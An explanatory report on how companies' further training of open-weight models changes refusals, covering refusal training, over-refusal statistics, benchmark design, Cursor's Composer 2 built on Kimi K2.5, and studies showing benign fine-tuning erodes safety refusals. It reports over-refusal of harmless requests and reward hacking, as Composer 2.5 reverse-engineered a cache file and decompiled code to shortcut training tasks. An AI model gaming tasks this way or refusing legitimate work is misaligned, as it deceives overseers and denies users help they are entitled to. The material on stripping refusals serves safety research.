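# How further training by companies changes what open-weight AI models refuse

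## Open weights, further training and refusals

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a language model, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Companies download such models, train them further on their own data, and sell the result or use it in-house. Open-weight chat models have usually learned to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Further training can leave those refusals unchanged, weaken them by accident, remove them on purpose or replace them with another policy.

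*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on China's open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), notes that many people call a model "open source" rather than "open-weight" only if its release includes the training data and code, which few developers publish. The same brief puts the Chinese share of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, at 63% in September 2025. A year later Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reported that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese-built and open-weight. Nobody has complete figures on use, because no one collects data from the copies that companies run on their own machines.

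### From pretraining to a deployed copy

Cisco, the networking company, has documented the full process of turning another firm's model, Meta's Llama 3.1, into its own. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 by adjusting its weights to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This produced a "base" model, which continues text but has not been trained in conversation. Meta then post-trained a copy to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests, and released both versions. Up to that point, Meta decided what text to train on, what to leave out, and what the chat version would refuse.

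Releasing a model's weights ends most of that control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filter that ships alongside the model, retrain the model itself, and pass copies on, and that no central party can monitor what they do. The developer also cannot take back a bad release. When OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o turned out in April 2025 to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

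Cisco started from Meta's raw version, with 8 billion parameters. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes the first step, continued pretraining, which is more next-word prediction on cybersecurity text that Cisco chose. The resulting model had more knowledge of security but still could not hold a conversation. Cisco then did its own post-training twice, producing a chat model (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*) and a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*). Cisco published these models, so other companies can download them and train them further. Casper and colleagues observe that such chains, which often span several countries,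 make it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm.

Whoever runs the finished model controls the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the filters, and who may log in. Yang and colleagues report strong safety performance for the reasoning model "when deployed with appropriate system prompts and guardrails", but anyone who downloads the weights doesn't have to use them.

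### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example prompts paired with the answers it should produce, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. It uses the same next-word prediction as pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Cisco fine-tuned its reasoning model on about two million examples, including some safety data.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt instead of copying a set one. A grader scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Cisco's procedure drew five answers per prompt and had a program mark each one right or wrong. Anything the grader doesn't check can go wrong. Yang and colleagues at one stage got correct final answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, because the program checked only the answer. They had to add a penalty to stop this.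 Cisco also trains on preferences, a related method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

A company can do either kind of training at low cost with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes the downloaded weights and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, for each large weight matrix *W*. The adapted model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, the company trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It can ship the adapter as a separate file or merge it permanently into the model.

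### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The datasets can be very small. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a recipe with 80 harmful requests, eight stock refusals shared among them, and 80 ordinary instructions. It trains a low-rank adapter for three passes over this data.

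Models do not always learn the intended rule from such examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four raw models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the wording of the safety answers. With the usual wording, an apology followed by a reason, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the requests in one harmful set, but with only 39% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It declined to explain how to blow up either a house or a balloon. Refusing a legitimate request in this way is called over-refusal. When Kim and Kim deleted the apology and kept the reason, compliance stayed at 2% on the same harmful set and rose to 71% on the harmless set. On a second harmful set, it rose from 2% to 6%. They attribute the over-refusal to the model learning to associate a stock apology, repeated over hundreds of examples, with surface features such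 as the words "blow up".

Developers can train a model to give safe answers instead of training it to refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares the two approaches. A model trained to give safe answers can provide whatever part of the help is safe, so it may rarely refuse and still give little dangerous help. A low refusal count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unsafe.

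### Raw and chat starting models

A company can adapt either a chat model or a raw model. A chat model has already been trained to refuse some requests, and further training can weaken those refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that safety-trained models often refuse harmful prompts much less after fine-tuning on data from a specialized field. A raw model has had little or no refusal training, so it has few refusals to weaken, and the company has to train its own. Cisco started from Meta's raw model, which never had the safeguards of Meta's chat model, so if Cisco's chat model refused less than Meta's, it would not be because Cisco's training had removed those safeguards.

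Raw models do refuse some harmful requests, however. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 LessWrong post, tested three raw models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The raw models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. In two of the three model families, chat training appeared to strengthen an existing refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that raw Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public, refused 56% of unsafe prompts and 5.5% of safe ones.

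Commenters on the LessWrong post doubted that these models were strictly raw. Developers now filter pretraining text for safety and mix in synthetic text and instruction-and-answer data, some of it written by earlier chat models. Some evidence supports the commenters' doubt. Pythia, an older model with a well-documented text collection, refused only 13% of harmful requests under a plain prompt. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from Olmo's training text that contain paragraphs opening with phrases like "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Some developers may add such text on purpose. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that safety reflections in the pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on a raw model from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a second variant, before any fine-tuning. But LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, and it predates ChatGPT, so it cannot have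 been trained on ChatGPT transcripts. Leaked chat text therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Still, a company would be unwise to rely on refusals of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that Olmo's refusal rate on unsafe prompts was 38% or 82% depending on whether a space or a paragraph break came before the word "Okay" at the start of its answer. Fine-tuning a raw model into a product determines how its answers begin, so it could raise or lower the refusal rate even if no one was thinking about safety.

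### Willingness, ability and the hosting service

Whether a person gets dangerous help from a model depends on what the model refuses, how well it can answer, and what safeguards the hosting service has. Post-training mostly determines what a model refuses. Its ability to answer well comes largely from pretraining, so some developers leave hazardous material out of the pretraining data. The service's safeguards are filters, account checks and monitoring, which run on the host's machines and are not included with downloaded weights.

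Take one request. An employee pastes in a script from a compromised server and asks what it does and how it spreads.

A request to a hosted model may never reach the weights, because a filter can stop it first. The filter can also let the request through and block the answer, and the provider can change the filter overnight. The provider also knows which account sent the request. The employee usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or the filter. Hall describes a real case of this kind from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The commercial American models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and its investigators turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

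A downloaded chat model relies on its own training to decline requests, with no outside filter unless the company running it installs one. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warns that businesses using these models will in some contexts need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products.

An adapted copy can differ from the original model in willingness, in ability, or in both. Suppose a security firm has trained the model on incident reports, and the copy now answers readily and probably better than the original would have. Suppose a retailer has also trained the model, on customer-service chats, and has weakened its refusals without noticing. A count of refusals would not distinguish the retailer's copy from the security firm's, because both answer just as readily, but the retailer's copy may get the script wrong.

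*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. To use invented figures, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and complies with 5% of the requests scores 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 0.57, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. If training on specialist text instead raises its accuracy to 80% and leaves its refusals unchanged, the score rises only to 0.04. The score is a rough guide, because accuracy and compliance are measured on different sets of prompts and a model might comply mainly with the requests it is least able to answer correctly.

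### How refusals are measured

A refusal benchmark needs prompts, a fixed way of running them, and a judge. The prompts should come in two groups, because a low refusal rate is bad on harmful prompts but good on legitimate ones. The most useful legitimate prompts are those that look harmful. XSTest, the set that Wang and colleagues used, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. Without the safe prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues nearly produced such a model by making Olmo begin every answer with an apology. It refused almost every unsafe prompt, along with harmless ones such as how to stop a Python process. Which prompts count as legitimate also depends on the standard applied, and a bank's help desk and a security team could reasonably sort the same prompts differently.

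The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases. *Base LLMs refuse too* used this method and acknowledged that it would miss refusals worded differently. Most recent work gives the prompt and the answer to a second language model, which judges whether the answer is a refusal. These judgments need to be checked against those of people. Kim and Kim report agreement of 0.81 with human raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

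The judge's categories matter at least as much as its accuracy. When asked for the script, a model may refuse by saying that it will not help, or deflect by offering some paragraphs on keeping servers up to date and never getting to the script. Kim and Kim's category for deflection, "pseudo-compliance", covers partial refusals and overly cautious answers. A model that lacks the knowledge may give a confident wrong answer or what the LessWrong post calls an "incompetent refusal", saying that it does not understand or is not capable. Only the remaining answers give real help.

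Labelling answers only as "refused" or "not refused" does not separate harmful answers from other non-refusals. Raw Olmo failed to refuse 44% of the unsafe prompts, but the judge labelled only 27% of all its answers harmful. That label included answers that only began to comply or only repeated the request.

### A paired test, worked through

To find out how further training changed refusals, an evaluator gives the starting model and the adapted model the same prompts, with the same system prompt, sampling settings and judge. OpenAI's safe-completion study shows why so much has to stay fixed. It includes a controlled comparison in which only the style of safety training differs, and a comparison of two commercial models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Because the commercial models also differ in architecture, data and ability, comparing them gives weaker evidence about the cause of any difference.

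Here is an invented example. A company fine-tunes a chat model, and an evaluator runs 200 harmful and 200 legitimate prompts through both versions.

| Answer | Harmful, starting | Harmful, adapted | Legitimate, starting | Legitimate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 170 | 140 | 16 | 12 |
| Deflection | 14 | 25 | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong or ignorant | 6 | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| Useful help | 10 | 20 | 150 | 164 |

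On harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell from 85% to 70%. To judge whether chance could explain the drop, the evaluator looks at the prompts on which the two versions disagreed. If, out of *n* = 200 prompts, the starting model alone refused *b* = 38 and the adapted model alone refused *c* = 8, the drop is (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 15 points. Its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, or about 3.2 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 9 to 21 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If the evaluator had used a separate set of 200 prompts for each model, the interval would have been wider, about 7 to 23 points, because one set could by chance be harder than the other.

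Over-refusal changed little, from 8% to 6% of legitimate prompts. If 10 of these prompts were refused only by the starting model and 6 only by the adapted model, the interval for the change runs from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 2. Useful help with harmful requests doubled, from 5% to 10%, but most of the lost refusals became deflections and mistakes. If 14 prompts drew useful help only from the adapted model and 4 only from the starting model, the interval for that increase is about 1 to 9 points, so the increase is probably real but could be very small.

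These intervals account for the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and from running each prompt only once. Models that sample their words at random can answer the same prompt differently from run to run. Over eight runs of the same 200 unsafe prompts, raw Olmo's refusal rate had a standard deviation of about 5 points. Running each prompt several times reduces that noise but does not make up for having too few prompts. With 50 harmful prompts and the same proportions, the interval for lost refusals would run from about 2 to 28 points, and the interval for useful harmful help would include zero.

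## How companies build their own models on open ones

To compare an adapted model's refusals with those of its starting model, an evaluator has to know what the starting model was and be able to run both. Companies differ widely in how much of this they allow. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, did not name the starting model when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. Later that month it published a detailed account of how it had adapted another developer's open-weight model to make Composer 2.

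### The unnamed model under Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March. In its announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor gave prices and benchmark scores and credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". That run started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Cursor did not name the model in the announcement.

A developer who posts as Fynn worked this out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a local proxy, a program that records what passes between an application and the internet, and found a model identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The request revealed the model's origin only because the identifier included it. The previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception. Fynn thought the gap in Composer 2 was "probably an oversight", and Cursor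 quickly closed it.

Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", meaning reinforcement learning. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the starting model but said that only about a quarter of the total compute had gone into Moonshot's model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Refusal training can take very little compute, so Composer 2 could have kept or lost most of Kimi's refusals whatever Cursor's share of the compute.

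Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", as eWEEK reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced the next day, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

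The episode also raised the question of whether Cursor had complied with Moonshot's licence. Moonshot releases its K2 models under the permissive MIT licence with one added term, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The term requires a product that uses the model or a derivative to "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. In February 2026, Cursor's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month, about eight times the threshold. VentureBeat wrote that Cursor may not originally have met the requirement. Moonshot did not mention the term in its statement or say whether the partnership had replaced it. With Moonshot satisfied, the dispute went no further than commentary.

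### How Cursor trained it

Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in what it published next. Rush identified the model in the opening paragraph of *A technical report on Composer 2* and thanked its developers. The report itself, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), explains the choice. Cursor considered three open-weight models, all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. It tested how well each answered questions about software libraries, reconstructed a file after a long series of edits, and predicted the text of Cursor's private code. Kimi did best on the library questions, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek, and DeepSeek did best on the other two tests. Cursor cited Kimi's overall strength and its efficiency on Cursor's infrastructure, and did not name refusals among its criteria.

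Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset. It used most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended these to 256,000 so the model could handle long sessions, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. To check that continued pretraining was worth the money, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on a Qwen model. It gave copies of the model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned more reward during reinforcement learning.

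Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its product. An agent such as Composer works inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results. The training environments had the same kinds of tools as the real harness, so the model could read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. Each environment was an isolated virtual machine. Cursor updated all the weights instead of training a low-rank adapter.

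The score for each attempt depended on whether the code was correct, how concise it was and whether it followed good engineering practice. Cursor added smaller rewards for style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. It also charged the model for effort, using the formula

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)),

where *x* combines the length of the model's output with the number of steps it took, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, values chosen here for illustration, 3 units of effort cost 2 points and 15 units cost 6. Extra work therefore costs the model most on easy tasks, where it should be quick, and relatively little on hard ones.

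A refusal would receive almost no penalty under this formula, but it would leave the code unfixed and so score badly on correctness. If Kimi refused any of the training tasks, the updates would have tended to make those refusals rarer. Cursor also penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. Such a penalty can preserve old behaviour, but Cursor computed it on coding tasks, so it would protect refusals of other requests only indirectly. These details are not enough to work out how Composer 2 responds to a harmful request without testing it.

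The training made the model much better at the kind of coding Cursor's engineers do. On CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor drew from those engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, close to the 63.9 that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on it, while Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness and Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi.

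### No published safety test

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* includes no safety evaluation or refusal rate for Composer 2. Besides coding accuracy, Cursor tested how the model handles ambiguous prompts and interruptions, how well it follows instructions, whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question, and how good its code and comments are. None of these tests covers requests to write malware or break into a server, which a coding agent can receive. Cursor restricted internet access from the training machines, which limits the damage a model can do during training but doesn't measure what it will agree to do for customers.

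Cursor mentions refusals only once, in a footnote about OpenAI's models. On Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks that Cursor gave to GPT-5.4 and three that it gave to GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor scored these tasks as zero. The refusals show that a safety filter can treat at least some tasks on an ordinary coding benchmark as dangerous. Cursor does not report whether Composer 2 or Kimi refused any of the same tasks.

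It is also unclear how many refusals Composer 2 started with. It would have had many to weaken only if Cursor started from a post-trained version of Kimi K2.5, and Cursor does not specify whether the weights were raw or already post-trained. It calls Kimi K2.5 its "base model", but uses the phrase to mean the model it built on. The Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's benchmark results can work as an agent, which suggests that it was post-trained, but Cursor may have trained a different version from the one it benchmarked.

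Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named Kimi K2.5 from the start and said that the new model was built on the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as Composer 2. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. An agent creates each task by deleting a feature from a working codebase, and the model in training has to rebuild the feature and pass the original tests. Cursor also added a way to correct a single mistake in a long session. It inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of available tools, records how the hint changes the model's word probabilities, and trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. Cursor mentions using this method for coding style and communication. It might well work for refusals too, but Cursor does not describe trying that.

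The announcement reports no safety test either, although it describes some misbehaviour in training. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered its format to recover part of the code it was supposed to rewrite. In another it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor caught these shortcuts with monitoring tools. They are a warning that heavy reinforcement learning can teach unwanted behaviour, but the tasks were legitimate, so they are not evidence of which requests the model refuses.

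### Adaptations for other purposes

Cisco built its security models on Meta's Llama 3.1, using nearly the same sequence of training as Composer 2. Cisco was much more open about its models. Each model's full name begins with "Llama-3.1", anyone can download the weights, and Cisco published safety results. It also included safety data in the training.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Cisco's reasoning model |
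|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Coding agent | Coding agent | Cybersecurity work |
| Starting model | Kimi K2.5, raw or post-trained not stated | Same checkpoint | Raw Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Added data | Mostly code, then coding tasks | As before, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks | Security text, then about two million examples, some on safety |
| Training | Continued pretraining, short fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Same recipe with new methods | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
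| Published safety test | None in the technical report | None in the announcement | Yes |
| Access for outsiders | Through Cursor's product | Through Cursor's product | Downloadable weights |

The table has little detail on Cursor's data because the company has disclosed little. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

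Chip makers adapt models to run well on their own hardware. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that AMD has uploaded many converted versions of very large models. Converting a model or quantising it (storing its weights at lower precision to save memory) involves no new examples of what to answer or refuse. But companies such as EdgeRunner and Abliteration set out to change what a model refuses.

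Most companies publish much less than Cursor eventually did. VentureBeat reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and the coding companies CodeRabbit, Factory and Greptile are integrating Nemotron 3 Super, an American open-weight model from NVIDIA, into their agents. It does not report whether any of them train the model further, which an evaluator would need to know first.

### How many adapted models there are

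Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 models that users had derived from Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 from Google's. The Qwen figure was 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times that of Llama alone, which implies about 58,000 derivatives for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. By the end of November, the number of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). That increase is consistent with the 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives that people had been uploading each day.

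Alibaba told reporters in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). That is about twice Hugging Face's figure. Alibaba may be including models on other sites, but the article doesn't explain how Alibaba counted them, so Hugging Face's figure is safer to use.

Estimates of market share also vary. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, puts Qwen's share of derivatives at 40% or more in one passage and at 69% by February 2026 in another, presumably because the definitions differ. It is more consistent about Llama, at 10% or 11%, and puts Google's Gemma at about 10%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss it measures downloads, which had overtaken those of the French company Mistral, though a download may not lead to further training.

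These counts are a poor guide to what companies deploy. They include quantised copies that nobody has retrained, and one of the largest sources of derivatives is Unsloth, an account that publishes such copies along with versions ready for fine-tuning. They also include many models that few people use. 华尔街见闻 reported that in August, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% of all models there accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The counts leave out models that companies never upload, such as Composer 2, which probably has more users than almost any of the 170,000 Qwen derivatives.

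In the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, quantised, converted or adapted to particular hardware.

### Why companies adapt open models

Cost is the reason companies give most readily. According to 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's November report, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of web page design, at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens compared with $50. A company that handles millions of requests a day has a strong incentive to take the cheaper model and train it until it is good enough at the one job the company needs. Cursor did this with Composer 2, whose standard version costs $2.50 per million output tokens.

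Companies also want control. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and so has an interest in the matter, argues that no technology company would want to hand its core abilities to a black-box service it cannot control, as quoted by 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Cursor has since faced this problem. After SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. OpenAI later extended the deadline without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Moonshot could not cut Cursor off from Kimi K2.5 so easily, because the weights are public.

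Some companies have data they cannot send to a supplier. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running open models, mentions teams that need "air-gapped" systems, meaning machines not connected to outside networks. A bank can train a downloaded model on its customers' records and run it on such a machine.

VentureBeat argued in March 2026 that many companies choose Chinese models because Western developers offered few open models of the right size. Meta had delayed its largest Llama 4 model indefinitely, Google's Gemma 3 stopped at 27 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b activates only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. VentureBeat also repeated a rumour among developers that gpt-oss responds poorly to heavy further training, but offered no measurements. Cursor's shortlist of three Chinese models is consistent with the argument about size. Larger Western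 models have since become available, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion.

A company that grows large enough may stop adapting other people's models. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*).

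### Tracing a refusal to its source

Suppose a Cursor customer had asked Composer 2, on the day it launched, to explain a script from a compromised server, and it had refused. The refusal could have come from Moonshot's training, Cursor's training, Cursor's system prompt or a filter on the service. Without the name of the starting model, nobody outside the company could have begun to work out which. An evaluator could have counted Composer 2's refusals but could not have compared them with the starting model's. A customer who had read a safety test of Kimi K2.5 would not have known that it was relevant to Composer 2.

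Now that Composer 2 is known to be built on Kimi K2.5, an evaluator can give both models the same prompts. But Composer 2 runs only inside Cursor's product, with Cursor's instructions and tools, so a difference in refusals might come from those rather than from the training. Cisco's models allow a much cleaner test because anyone can download Meta's raw model, Meta's chat model and Cisco's versions, and run them all with identical settings.

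The problem gets worse when companies build on models that are themselves adaptations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them. If one company in such a chain doesn't name the model it started from, every company after it is unable to trace its own model back to the original, and may not realise it.

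Researchers are developing ways to identify a model's ancestors without relying on its developer, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one. To test it, the researchers needed models with known origins, so they used ones whose uploaders had declared the starting model on Hugging Face. The method may work less well when a developer is trying to hide the starting model.

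## Refusals lost through training on harmless data

Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 to write better code as Composer 2, and it published nothing about how the training affected the model's refusals. In comparable experiments on smaller open-weight models, researchers found that training data with almost nothing harmful in it can remove a large share of a chat model's refusals, although some data and training methods do little or no damage.

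### The 2023 warning

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues first stated the problem clearly in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), they compromised chat models' safety training with a few deliberately harmful examples. They then found that training on Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened it. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with it.

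The models in that paper are now several generations old. In 2026, researchers repeated the experiment on newer models and examined their internals to see what had changed.

### How many refusals ordinary data removes

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, producing 138 adapted models. Most runs trained a low-rank adapter on 1,600 examples. They used a language model to judge each adapted model's answers to 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 models, compliance with those requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, the researchers' threshold for counting refusals as weakened.

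The table shows the adapter runs for seven of the eight models, with three runs per model and dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Runs that weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3 of 21 | Mostly within a few points of zero |
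| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | Within a few points of zero |

Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on any of the three instruction datasets, it complied with between 34% and 59%. After training on the maths or medical data, it complied with at most 1.4%. When asked how to rob a bank, the original model and the copy trained on maths refused, but the copy trained on Alpaca began a numbered plan.

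How many refusals a model loses depends partly on chance. Repeating a training run with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A company that tested one version of its model therefore can't assume that the next version will refuse as much, even if it is trained on the same data.

The training method also affects how many refusals a model loses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 Alpaca examples. Updating all the weights raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 6% to 75% for Llama and from 7% to 64% for Qwen. When they trained a low-rank adapter instead, the share was 2% for Llama and 5% for Qwen. With 5,000 examples, the adapter's figures rose to 45% for Llama but only 9% for Qwen.

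The full-training recipe was harsh, at least for Llama. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after training on 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000. Guessing would earn 25%. A company would probably notice a loss that large and train more gently. It might not notice the smaller loss in Qwen, whose MMLU score fell only from 74% to 70% after training on the same 100 examples, which removed most of its refusals.

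In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training on ordinary data had almost no effect on refusals. They scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Training Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca raised its average score on one benchmark only from 1.01 to 1.13. Yet in experiments by Cao and colleagues, training the same model on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful compliance from almost zero to between 34% and 59%.

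This could be because Wang, Hu and colleagues used cleaner data, half the learning rate, and a smaller adapter attached to fewer of the model's matrices. Their result shows that a company can train on ordinary data without losing many refusals, but not that it can do so with every training recipe.

### The opening words of an answer

One explanation is that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, and that safety training mostly changes those words. After writing "I can't", a model tends to complete the refusal, and after writing "1." it tends to continue with a list. Instruction datasets contain thousands of answers that start on the task immediately, so training on them could change how the model begins its answers without changing much else.

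If this is right, refusals should start to disappear early in training and come back when the model is made to begin its answers with the old opening. Experiments have found both effects. In the adapter runs that ended with weakened refusals, Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples and 22 points by the end. Guo and colleagues gave two versions of Llama extra refusal training, then fine-tuned each on 100 ordinary examples. When they made every answer begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", the rate of unsafe answers fell from 86% to 35% in one version and from 60% to 2% in the other.

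The model with the 35% figure often apologised and then helped anyway, so the opening of an answer does not fully determine whether a model refuses. The explanation also does not fit the maths data well. Those answers get straight to the task too, but training on them weakened refusals in only one of the seven models, OLMo-2-13B, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Cao and colleagues leave open why some data does so much more damage than other data.

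### Changes inside the model

Another explanation is that training shifts the internal features that carry refusal. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) extend the idea of a single refusal direction to a small group of directions in the model's activations. As they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts activated those directions less and less, and the model answered more of those prompts. But they measured this change while training on ten harmful examples, so it is weak evidence about harmless data.

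Cao and colleagues made a similar measurement on models trained on harmless data. In each original model, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations and separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe unchanged to every adapted model. They used it at both the last token of the user's request and the last token before the answer, where the model chooses its first word.

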